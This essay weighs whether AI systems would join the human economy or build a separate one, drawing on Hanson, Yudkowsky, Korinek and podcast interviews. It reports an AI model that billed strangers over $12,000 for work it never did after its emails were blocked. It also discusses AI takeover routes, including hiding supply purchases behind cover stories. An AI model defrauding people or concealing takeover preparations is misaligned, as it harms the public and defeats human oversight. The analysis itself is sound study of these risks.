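# Would AI systems join the human economy or build their own, and what would that mean for human control?

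## What it would mean for AI to have its own economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, manage shops and trade on financial markets, and some economists expect them eventually to do most of the world's work. They could integrate into the human economy, buying, selling, working and owning through the same firms, markets and laws as people. Or they could form a separate AI economy, in which they produce and trade mostly with one another. Which of these happens matters for human control because AI today runs on chips, electricity, money and legal permissions that people supply and can withhold.

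In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu whether AI systems would join the human economy or build their own. The two had worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI and were launching Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. Erdil replied that people who expect a separate AI economy probably do so because they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which AI programs improve at a runaway pace without matching growth in factories, chips or robots. He said that he and Besiroglu do not share that belief. Besiroglu added that AI would do far better using existing supply chains and markets than starting its own economy "on some island somewhere".

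Patel had raised the subject on behalf of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who cared less about where AIs would buy their parts than about when they would command more physical power than humans. It is easy to mistake an answer about trade for an answer about physical power, or the reverse.

### An economy as a network

An economy is a set of parties who trade with one another. Parties form clusters because they trade more with some than with others. A person trades tasks with colleagues inside a company, the company trades with others in its country, and the country trades with the world. One person therefore belongs to several economies at once, and where each one ends is largely a matter of convention. Trading relationships also change. Falling trade barriers have joined national economies into something close to a single one, and political upheaval has split joined economies apart.

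The AI sector consists of AI systems and the firms, chips, data centres, power plants and robots that run and produce them, whoever owns them. It has its own economy to the extent that its members deal with one another more than with everybody else, though no exact threshold makes it separate. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the word "permeability" for how far events in an economy of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) and events in the human economy can affect each other. They treat a fully permeable agent economy as the same thing as AI agents taking part in the human economy.

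How separate the AI sector looks also depends on whether its trade with humans is measured against its own output or the human economy's. Suppose it grew to fifty times the size of the human economy and sold only 2% of its output to people. Those sales would still equal the value of everything humans produce.

### From integration to autarky

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent, is about as integrated into the human economy as an AI can get, because nearly all of its main dealings are with people, including a landlord, a painter, shop assistants and buyers. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, the startup Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, a budget of $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and told it to open a profitable store. Within five minutes Luna had profiles on three job and classified-ad sites. It looked for a painter, interviewed job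 applicants by phone, turned down computer science and physics majors for lack of retail experience, and hired two people. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that the agent managed stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled shelves.

An enclave economy trades with the outside world but has few ties to the economy around it. An offshore oil field, for example, sells to the whole world but employs hardly anyone from the nearest town. The AI version would be a cluster of data centres, power plants and robot factories that sold software and drug designs to anyone and spent most of the proceeds on its own expansion. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), the economist Anton Korinek pointed to a faint present-day parallel in technology firms such as Google and Facebook, which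 spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018 alone. He estimated that this part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part had barely grown. The parallel fits the uneven growth better than it fits employment, because those firms had large human workforces and depended on human customers.

In another arrangement, the AI network remains formally tied to humans through ownership, but nearly all transactions are between machines. Tomašev and colleagues give a hypothetical example with robots. Robot A asks a nearby robot, B, to do a job and offers to pay for its time and energy. Before agreeing, B pays an online agent, C, for information about where other robots are and whether the price is fair. A and B can also trade their own sensor data to C. Each robot may have a human owner, and the money may end up in a human's account, but no person needs to know that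 these deals took place.

Parts of an AI economy already exist. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though its users talk more than they trade. High-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares faster than people can react, is a closer precedent, and it shows that activity "on paper" can still do harm. Many researchers trace the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, to automated traders responding to one another. People bore the losses because they owned the shares.

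Autarky is the state of an economy that trades with no one outside it. An AI example would be a colony that dug its own ore, made its own chips and power, and shipped nothing out. None exists, but Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, showed that standard economic theory has room for one. The model treats humans and machines alike, as entities that absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves and that supply labour in return. Total output is

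Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T),

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are human and machine labour, Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivities, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. What humans absorb and what machines absorb must add up to Y, and the population of each kind grows or shrinks with what it gets. A machine-only economy is the case in which the human terms are zero. It can last if production is possible with no human labour at all, and if machines turn out at least as much as they use up. Korinek's conclusion is that an economy "by the machines for the machines" is possible. That settles a point of logic, and leaves it to engineers to say whether real mines and chip factories could meet the two conditions.

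### Trade, survival and control

Arguments about a separate AI economy may concern any of three questions: whom AIs trade with, whether they could survive alone, and who can stop or direct them. The answers can be completely independent of each other.

Two human examples from Patel's conversation show that economic independence and power don't always go together. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, support themselves and trade with practically nobody, yet Erdil remarked that the United States could probably invade if it wanted to. The East India Company traded with Indians constantly and depended on their labour, but it ended up ruling them.

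Current AI-run businesses give little reason to think that AI systems could survive economically without people. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026), published in September, describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero, while running the models had cost about $2,800 and their purchases another $360. Three days is a short time to build any business from nothing, and results look better where humans have already built one. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the three companies raised its monthly revenue by 127.7% under the AI system's management, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. All of these agents depended on human customers, human payment systems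 and computing that somebody else provided, so even high profits would be weak evidence that AI systems could survive without people.

### Who would choose

"AI would do better inside the human economy" is an argument about somebody's interests, and it changes with the somebody.

In the simplest case, humans own the machines and want something back from them, whether goods, services or money, so they have no reason to pay for an AI economy that sends nothing out. Tomašev and colleagues call a fully sealed agent economy "useless", which is right from the owners' point of view, since only the AIs inside it would benefit. It is hard to imagine a profit-seeking owner ordering autarky, but such an owner could easily want an enclave, meaning a network of machines that trade with each other and pay dividends to shareholders.

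In an AI-run firm, humans own the business but an AI makes the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers", where AI agents hire people for the physical work. Such a firm may choose its trading partners to make the profit its owners asked for, and still do things they would never have approved. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, humans set the goal, but one model, Qwen 3.8, chose its own methods. After it sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

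AIs with goals of their own might still prefer human suppliers if these were cheapest, but shareholders' desire for a return would not keep them trading with humans. These AIs include misaligned ones, whose goals differ from those their makers or users intended. Korinek distinguishes two ways machines could gain control of resources. They could respect property rights, starting with some resources and adding to them through higher productivity or greater patience, or they could violate those rights by outwitting people or using force. The argument from gains from trade assumes that AIs respect property rights, and whether they would is a separate question.

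It is also possible that nobody will choose whether AI has its own economy. Tomašev and colleagues argue that permeability, the degree to which an AI economy is open to the human one, results from human decisions but is not under any one actor's control. Thousands of companies may each let their purchasing agents deal with other agents because those agents answer faster, without any company deciding how the wider economy should be organized. AIs also might not act as a bloc. Erdil doubted that all AIs form a natural class, and compared them to the young people in an economy, who do not band together either. Hadfield and Koh's (2025) survey of the economics of AI agents lists how agents will interact with humans and with one another among the open questions.

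### Slow and fast takeoff

Much of the disagreement goes back to an older debate about takeoff, AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research project, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

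Even the "slow" version is fast by recent standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3%, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes 23 years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected the slow version because somebody will build a slightly worse form of any powerful AI first, and that version will already have transformed the world. AI would then enter the economy over several years, gaining customers and suppliers gradually, and the most capable systems would arrive in a world where AIs and people already had many economic ties.

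Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected this in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano. He expected economic output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He thought weaker AI would change little because of regulation. Self-driving cars need official approval before they can go on the road, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval takes months. An artificial general intelligence would then design its own molecular machinery and need neither permission nor customers. It would go from having almost no part in the economy to being self-sufficient, with no period of large-scale trade in between.

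A software-only takeoff is less extreme but could lead to a similar result. AI improves the code and training methods used to build AI, the improved AI does this better, and the loop runs on chips already in the data centre. AI could then become much more capable inside one company while farms, ports and factories carried on as before. The resulting system would have few trading links to lose and might be able to build substitutes for them, so people who expect this scenario have more reason to expect a separate economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think the loop would stall because progress needs chips, experiments, data and the wider economy to grow together, so AI would have to develop within the human economy.

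The type of takeoff would not settle whether AIs had their own economy. After a software-only takeoff, an AI would still run on chips and power supplied by humans, at least at first. A slow takeoff would build links between AIs and people, but those links might not last.

Output figures may not show in time which kind of takeoff is under way. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts at 1 unit out of 100 and grows tenfold every year while the rest stands still, total output goes from 100 to 109, then to 199, then to 1,099. AI advances at a steady rate throughout, but the economy fails Christiano's test for slowness because total output barely grows until the second year.

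Recent evidence partly supports both camps. In April 2025 Erdil expected AI that could do literally all remote work in about 2045. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that actual progress is 70–90% as fast as in that scenario. At 75%, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. This supports the faster forecasters on dates. But the update also moved closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's view of how takeoff would unfold. It now accounts for the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement has any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

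### What human control means

Human control means that humans, acting as owners, voters, courts and governments, can decide to direct, tax, change or stop AI systems and have those decisions take effect. A parliament that can pass a law against an AI system but cannot get people or machines to obey the law has no control over that system.

People can have control in this sense without making every decision. Luna runs Andon Market day to day, but the founders helped with the lease and permits and have said they will step in if necessary. That gives them at least as much say as most shareholders have in the companies they own.

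Erdil complained to Patel that talk of humans "losing control of the future" is nebulous. If control means that biological humans should make all the important decisions forever, Erdil would not expect that to hold in a million years even without AI. The objection is fair when control is defined that broadly, but weaker when the question is whether an order given to a particular system next year or in ten years would work.

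A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not force is used. Patel pointed out that it could happen peacefully, if an outmatched humanity negotiated and accepted meagre concessions. Besiroglu thought a peaceful takeover would be much less worrying, and possibly good for people, because they would gain access to a far larger economy. They might well end up richer than anyone alive today, though they would still have lost control.

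## The case that AI does better inside the human economy

Besiroglu's remark about the island rests on one of the oldest arguments in economics. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided pin-making into separate steps and made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith guessed that a man working alone could not have made twenty. But such a workshop makes sense only if people want to buy 48,000 pins a day. Smith's example of a market too small for specialists was the remote Scottish Highlands. A nail-maker there could make 300,000 nails a year, but he couldn't live by the trade because he couldn't sell even a thousand, which is one day's work.

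How far producers can specialise depends on how many customers they can reach, however skilled they are. An isolated colony of AI systems might make nails better than anyone ever has, but it would still have little use for the 300,000th nail. An economy that cuts itself off loses most of its customers and most of the specialists it could have bought from.

### Hanson's complaint about futurists

In *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay revised in 2001, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) turned this old argument against people who write about the future. He argued that those who expect radical new technologies also tend to expect them to be far too independent of everything else. He blamed human evolution, saying that our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed and that we still picture space colonies and thinking machines in the same way. He noted that self-sufficient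 colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants one.

A belief can have a suspicious origin and still be true, so the diagnosis proves little by itself. Hanson's examples are stronger evidence. One is the "genie" factory, an idea he took from the engineer Eric Drexler: a machine the size of a refrigerator that could build any standard consumer product, as well as copies of itself, from a digital design and a few chemicals. Hanson argued that nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of atoms, would directly cheapen only the physical equipment used in manufacturing. That equipment accounted for about 5% of GDP at the time, while manufacturing as a whole accounted for about 15%. To cheapen the rest, somebody would have to automate the whole process, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors,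 and fit it all into one device. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than any then available.

Anyone who asks whether AI could build its own economy has already assumed very capable AI, so that part of the objection has lost much of its force. The doubt about fitting everything into one device remains. Even if machines did all the work, spreading it over many specialised plants might be cheaper. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* uses computers to show what a general-purpose factory would have to achieve. Special-purpose signal processors were faster and used less energy, but general-purpose computers displaced most of them because mass production made the computers cheap and programming was easier than designing new hardware. A general-purpose factory would likewise have to save more on design and retooling than it wasted in time, energy and materials.

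Hanson's other important example is the "local singularity", in which a small country or a company makes an advance that helps it make further advances, until it can take over the world. The world economy doubled every thousand years or so before the Industrial Revolution and roughly every fifteen years by the time Hanson wrote, and he thought growth could speed up again. But he doubted that one part of the economy could speed up alone. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, for example, and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A local singularity needs a technology that is powerful enough to let its owner take over the world and whose progress depends only on itself. AI research is the obvious candidate today, though Hanson wrote that the world had never seen such a technology.

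He thought the question was whether people would choose autarky after weighing its benefits and costs, and he expected that they mostly would not, though he did not claim it was impossible. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, and the groups that traded remained far ahead.

Events since then have partly contradicted Hanson. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. That forecast failed. A single language model can now converse, write software and prove theorems, so software is more self-contained than he expected. But making such a model has taken chips from a worldwide supply chain and decades of writing by people all over the internet, which is the kind of dependence he had in mind.

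### Why not build in the desert?

In their 2025 interview, Patel asked Erdil about a version of the genie factory in which AI developers go to the desert and build a "Shenzhen", after the Chinese manufacturing city, full of robot factories that build more robot factories. Erdil thought this was much more plausible than a software-only singularity, but still a poor way to proceed. The semiconductor industry alone draws on materials from all over the world, so doubling it would cost even more than building one new industrial city. Data is also a problem. Training a leading model on only 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) would be very difficult, and AI companies learn a great deal from the reactions of their users, which a colony in the desert would not have.

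Erdil distinguished the smallest build-out that could work from the most efficient one. He accepted that a loop of AI and factories improving each other could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than a single desert city. But the fact that a small version could work is no reason to build it, just as most households with a garden could grow more of their own food but still buy it at the supermarket.

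One reason to build small would be that governments allowed nothing else. Erdil suspected that people imagine narrow scenarios because they expect regulation to block AI as it has held back housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight. He replied that those technologies offered much smaller gains, so the pressure to permit AI would be far greater. Besiroglu added that many Americans own houses or pension savings that would rise in value. This political forecast is weaker than the economic arguments around it. If most countries did keep AI out of most industries, building in the desert would become more attractive despite its inefficiency.

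Erdil and Besiroglu objected to the idea of a software-only singularity because many inputs have to grow together, and their objection also applies to an AI economy in the desert. Erdil's example was Thomas Edison, who tested many filaments before he had a good light bulb and then had to build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity. Besiroglu stressed demand, because an inventor can recover the fixed cost of experiments only if enough people buy the result, so a small economy will leave many good ideas unused.

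Erdil put rough numbers on two of the inputs. He gave the elasticity of output as about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, which means that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% and 1% more capital raises it by 0.3%. If those figures held for large changes, the effects of multiplying each input by ten would be

- labour alone: 10^0.6, or about 4 times the output;
- capital alone: 10^0.3, or about 2 times;
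- both together: 10^0.9, or about 8 times.

The formula probably overstates how much output grows when one input grows much faster than the others. With constant elasticities, output would rise without limit if labour did, even with no new machines. Erdil thinks it would stop rising, because labour and capital are poor substitutes. A data centre full of digital workers would add a vast amount of labour, but that labour needs machines, laboratories and ports to be worth much, and the human economy already has these.

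However, this argument doesn't require humans to supply the other inputs. A colony that expanded its own mines, factories and laboratories together would also scale everything at once. The human economy's advantage is that it has already expanded this way for centuries, which matters most to an AI sector that has few such facilities of its own.

### Ordering a million motors

Suppose an AI firm wants a million electric motors for its robots. It can order them for $100 each. To make them itself, it would need copper, steel, magnets and bearings, and therefore mines, smelters and several kinds of factory. Suppose the smallest supply chain worth building costs $3 billion and can then produce motors for $40 each. Each of the million motors would cost $3,040 in total, about thirty times the price of ordering one. These figures are invented, but the general result does not depend on them. The supplier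 can charge $100 because its copper comes from mines that also serve cable-makers and builders, so each motor has to cover only a tiny share of a mine's cost.

Building a smaller smelter would help less than it seems. Hanson gave the rule of thumb in his 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later published as a book. A plant's throughput grows with its volume, while the cost of the equipment grows roughly with its surface area, so

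cost ∝ capacity^(2/3).

A smelter with a thousandth of the capacity would therefore cost a hundredth as much, so each tonne of capacity would be ten times as expensive.

*Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI in manufacturing, explains why it would be costly for the firm to use its own general-purpose robots instead of specialised equipment. If making a product takes 1,000 motions, a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each perform one motion can replace 1,000 robots. If each machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. The chain pays for itself only over long production runs, though, so a firm that needs a million motors once is in the same position as the Highland nail-maker. According to the essay, AI should also make specialised machines much cheaper to design. That would help existing suppliers,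 but a newcomer would also need to make fewer motors before its own factory was worthwhile.

Delay could be an even bigger disadvantage than the cost of the mines. If a firm could double its robots every year by ordering parts, but took five years to build its own supply chain, a rival that kept ordering would multiply its robots 32-fold before the firm made its first motor. This assumes that human suppliers could keep up with the rival's orders, which is plausible for a million motors but less so for a billion.

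Patel has extended this reasoning to AIs that decide to leave the human economy. He argues that AI-run companies could in theory build their own civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from humans, who begin with nearly all the computing power and capital. An AI that left would therefore lose out to the AIs that stayed, so nobody would need to persuade every AI to remain. Patel adds that human rules must not be so burdensome that they cancel the advantage of staying.

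The argument is strongest for AIs that want to grow as fast as possible. An AI content with a small, slow-growing colony could fall behind and still survive, as the people of North Sentinel Island have. Competition also rewards whoever uses the best suppliers, so it would help humans only as long as the best suppliers were human.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun this argument nearly a decade before their debate. In a September mailing-list post, *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a sudden takeover using nanotechnology would probably need at least a small country or a very large company, and that a small laboratory could manage it only if AI had already learned to do part of the design work. Hanson (1999) replied the same day, "Fair enough". At that point they disagreed little about how large a self-sufficient group would have to be if AI stayed weak.

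By 2008 AI was at the centre of the dispute, though Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as the simpler case. Yudkowsky (2008) began *Total Nano Domination* with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped to use computers to build better tools for building computers. Engelbart still had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. Yudkowsky agreed that replacing these suppliers would have been very expensive. But he pointed out that customers cannot improve what their suppliers do, a drawback of buying that the argument from specialisation leaves out. In his words, "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally". If the firm with the robots finds a better way to smelt copper, it gains little unless it owns a smelter. If it owns the whole chain, better copper makes better motors, which make better mining robots, and so on.

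A nanofactory would be the extreme case, needing little from the outside economy because it could find usable atoms almost anywhere and build its own solar cells. Yudkowsky thought that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let the Soviet Union take over the world, because making more computers requires chip factories. A nanofactory with a good library of designs might have been enough, because it "swallows its own supply chain". He expects an advanced AI to design molecular machinery for itself, which would give it the same independence from outside suppliers.

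Yudkowsky admitted that self-reproduction comes in degrees. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still depend on someone else for one expensive chip. But he thought most of the gain in speed comes only when people no longer handle any of the steps, because until then the machines have to wait for them.

Hanson answered that automated production need not be local. One group of machines could specialise in magnets and another in bearings, and they could ship parts to each other as human firms do. Yudkowsky countered that the typical computer used its own processors for hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialists, even though sending data costs almost nothing. He granted that this proved nothing about factories. Hanson noted in a later post that computing was already becoming less local, and he has turned out to be right. People now send their hardest questions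 to AI models running on specialised chips in remote data centres.

We can't infer from that where robots would make motors. Hanson himself listed forces that favour local plants, such as transport costs, more varied products and the fear of depending on foreigners. He also accepted in his nanotechnology scenarios that a factory able to copy itself in much less than a year could give its first owner a large and sudden cost advantage. So Yudkowsky's mechanism would work if such a factory existed. The dispute is about how likely it is that a human or an AI would build one before the rest of the world has something nearly as good.

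The answer affects human control as well as cost. Hanson observed that the more manufacturing depends on outside suppliers, the harder it would be for an AI to build the equipment for a takeover undetected. An AI that orders a million motors leaves a trail of invoices, deliveries and payments. Yudkowsky thought that a clever AI would invent cover stories, and that it might need only a few custom proteins, which laboratories already ordered by post. Hanson found it hard to believe that a few proteins could grow into an industry stronger than the rest of the world. Buying from humans gives them a chance to notice the purchases, but to stop a takeover they would also have to recognise what the purchases are for and be able to refuse the order.

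### From starting to staying

Near the end of the debate, Hanson said he thought it more likely that many AI developers would share standards and build on each other's work, so the AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky objected that this addressed the wrong worry, and that it is much easier to show that AIs would not race ahead of one another than to show that AIs as a group would not race ahead of humans.

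His objection is a good one on the economics of specialisation. Smith's argument favours large markets, whether the participants are humans or AIs. Hanson's machines that ship magnets and bearings to each other can have a full division of labour without any humans. The case against a lone AI on an island is therefore much stronger than the case against a large network of AIs that trade mostly with each other.

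For the firm with the motors, the balance could change quickly. At a saving of $60 a motor, its own $3 billion supply chain would break even at 50 million motors. If the firm orders one million in the first year and doubles its order every year, the seventh order alone is for 64 million. Buying from humans lets the firm grow until it is large enough to stop. It would still have good reasons to buy its first million motors from people, but by the seventh year it would keep doing so only if they could match the price of machine-made motors.

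## The case that AI trade would drift away from humans

The firm with the motors would leave its human suppliers once machine-made motors became cheaper. It might leave sooner, because the price is only part of the cost of buying a motor. A buyer also has to find the supplier, explain the order, agree on terms, check the delivery and get its money back if the motors are faulty. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. If they are much lower between AI systems than between AI systems and people, trade could move towards AI suppliers one order at a time, without any AI having to plan a separate economy or even notice that it was helping to build one.

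Suppose a human-run factory sells a box of parts for $100 and an AI-run factory sells the same box for $105. Dealing with the human factory takes emails, a phone call and two days of waiting, which cost the buyer $10. Dealing with the AI factory costs $1. The buyer would pay $110 in total with the human factory and $106 with the AI factory, so the AI factory gets the order even though it is the less efficient producer.

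On a $1 million order, a $9 difference in transaction costs would be trivial next to a 5% difference in price, but on a three-cent purchase, any human involvement costs more than the goods. So the cost of dealing with people would probably push AIs away from trading with them in small, frequent purchases, such as data and computing time, long before it did so in shiploads of copper, if it ever did.

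AI trade could drift away from humans even while trade with humans keeps growing. Suppose AIs start out trading as much with people as with one another. If trade among AIs then doubles every year while trade with people grows by 10%, after ten years trade with people will have more than doubled but will make up only about 0.25% of the total. Human businesses might be having their best decade ever while most new technology and investment came from deals between AIs.

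The ease of trading between AIs puts people at a disadvantage only where a person has to respond. A factory with human owners and workers can still put an AI agent in charge of its sales, and other AIs could then order from it as easily as from a fully automated plant.

### The weakest step

Production lines have many such points. In a June 2026 discussion with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, Patel argued that people would become hard to fit into production even where they would otherwise be worth hiring. The argument uses the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model a product works only if every step in making it goes right, so the reliabilities of the steps multiply.

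Take a product with ten steps. If machines do every step with 99% reliability, the share of products that work is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

If a person does one of the steps with 90% reliability, it is

0.99⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 0.822.

If a working product sells for $1,000 and a faulty one is worthless, the person's mistakes cost $82 per item. A firm that could have a machine do that step for $50 would earn more by using the machine, even if the person worked for free. If the product sold for $100,000, the mistakes would cost about $8,200 per item, because one bad step wastes the work of all the others. Including people therefore costs more as the rest of the line becomes more valuable, even if their work is as good as ever.

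At present the same arithmetic often protects human jobs. Patel thought it could explain why AI has not replaced more lawyers and accountants, whose clients pay to be certain that nothing has gone wrong. Trammell mentioned a recent model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a firm could automate nine-tenths of a job, but only at lower quality, so it may automate none of it. Trammell agreed that firms could later drop the human from the last tenth because the human lowers the quality or speed of the whole job.

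Patel expects future production to run on AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate not in words but in "neuralese", the numbers AI models compute with internally. For an AI running at a thousand times human speed, waiting one minute for a reply would be like a person waiting nearly 17 hours.

But a mistake ruins the product only if nobody catches it. An inspection that caught nine out of ten of the person's mistakes would raise that step's success rate from 90% to 99%, and AI could make inspection very cheap. Software can also do other work while it waits for the person. The argument is therefore strongest where errors stay hidden or the next step cannot wait, as in running a chemical plant minute by minute, and weaker for work such as building a house. It also applies to humans only as workers, since a person can own a production line or buy its products without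 working on it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to the idea that AI would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or keeping other insects off crops, though people usually take the reply to mean that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we want. A million ants could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor in a day, and they would eat roughly two kilograms of food in that day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour.

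We can't hire ants to clean because we can't tell them which floor to clean, and even if we could, they wouldn't remember the agreement for five minutes. The possible gains from trade are large, but the transaction costs exceed them.

The comparison fails here because humans can talk, negotiate and sign contracts, and today's AI models learned to communicate from human writing. The two sides could also make a deal without understanding all of each other's ideas. "Leave this valley and we will build you a better town" is a clear offer, even if nobody in the valley could understand why the AI wanted them to leave.

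Trade takes more than communication. People can give dogs and horses instructions and rewards, but mostly we own them instead of trading with them. Trade also requires that the other party can do something that no cheaper tool can. Farmers replaced horses with tractors even though the horses understood their drivers as well as ever. Humans might even end up worse placed than ants, since ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can.

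Unlike horses, people own property. Someone whose work was no longer worth buying could still rent out land or live off shares, as many retired people do today. That would count as trade with AIs, but it would last only as long as the AIs respected people's property rights.

### Copying instead of buying

Human specialists trade partly because they can't transfer their skills to each other. A surgeon can't give an electrician twenty years of practice, so each has to pay the other for their work. An AI model's abilities are stored in a file, which its owner can copy in minutes and can sometimes merge with another model's. An AI that needed surgical skills could copy a model that had them. At the extreme, the AI sector would consist of billions of copies of a few models, which would have little reason to buy expertise from anyone.

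Copying would reduce trade in skills between AIs as well as trade with humans, so this separate economy would be more like one enormous firm than a market.

There may already be a small sign of this drift. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, on AI agents that pay to use AI models. Of the payments it could locate, 88.1% came from the United States and 0.1% from China. Chainalysis's research director, Eric Jardine, suggested that Chinese developers often use open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which they can run on their own machines without paying an outside supplier. China's ban on cryptocurrency trading could also explain much of the gap.

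Even if AIs can be copied, they still have several reasons to specialise. Copying an AI doesn't copy physical resources such as a copper mine, and the companies that own the best models sell access to them but keep the files, so others can't copy them. Even AIs with the same abilities may work better in separate jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran vending machines in the company's offices. Anthropic gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, built on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two shared many blind spots. An agent that only designed merchandise was a better addition, and Anthropic thought this was partly because its role was clearly separate. So AIs can gain from dividing up work,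 though copies of the same model are poor at checking each other.

### Steel and mining robots

In a 2016 essay, *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests why machines might end up making everything for one another. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each decision makes commercial sense, but by the end people no longer take part in the trade.

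Alexander simplified this to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading even if no one else wanted steel or robots. The loop's growth depends on how much steel each robot produces. Suppose a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and produces two tonnes before it wears out. Each generation is then twice as large as the last, and after ten generations there are 1,024 robots for every one at the start. If a robot produces less than one tonne, the loop dies out.

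Alexander had two answers to this picture. Companies arise to serve people, or to serve other companies that serve people, so nobody would have a reason to found a loop that serves no one. People also put up the money for the first companies, so humans should be the ultimate shareholders, however many funds own other funds. Alexander wasn't certain of this, and thought a loop might still form by accident, as when two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. A long chain of companies could also drift from its purpose because each serves the next slightly wrongly. If every company preserved 99% of what the final customer wanted, only about 37% would remain after a hundred companies.

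The runaway book price is weak evidence for a lasting loop, because the algorithms only changed a number on a web page. A loop of mines and factories is unlikely to keep running by accident.

It could easily happen on purpose, though. Alexander asked why a rich person would want to pay for such a loop, and Patel and Trammell suggested an answer in their June 2026 conversation. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could turn much of Meta's value into dividends and spend them, but prefers to have the company build more data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others. In the long run they would own most of the wealth, and the economy would produce what they wanted.

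In the robot example, an owner who reinvests everything has 1,024 robots after ten generations, while one who takes a quarter of the steel as income has 58. The larger loop would meet both of Alexander's conditions, since a human wanted it and owns it. It could still run for decades without selling anything to a person. The example doesn't show whether owning such a loop would give anyone real power over it.

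Ordinary human spending might not keep the two economies connected either. Patel observed that people want things that machines make, but machines have no use for coffee from a human barista. Money would therefore flow from people to the machine economy and come back mainly as dividends, rent or taxes. Imas replied that in many services, people are partly paying for human involvement. In an experiment with real money, people valued an art print much more highly when told that a person, rather than an AI, had made it. The human print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, presumably because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Similarly, a doctor might keep a job by explaining a machine's diagnosis.

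How much people would spend on one another depends on how soon they had enough of everything else. Trammell compared economists today to a Mongolian of the distant past who might predict that once everybody had plenty of horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though it could go either way. If AIs had wants of their own, people's spending on one another would matter less. Imas saw no reason to assume that a fully autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans.

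### AI shopkeepers and human customers

All of this concerns AIs more capable than those now used in business. Trials with current systems give some idea of how much friction arises when AIs deal with people, and so far the AIs have caused much of it.

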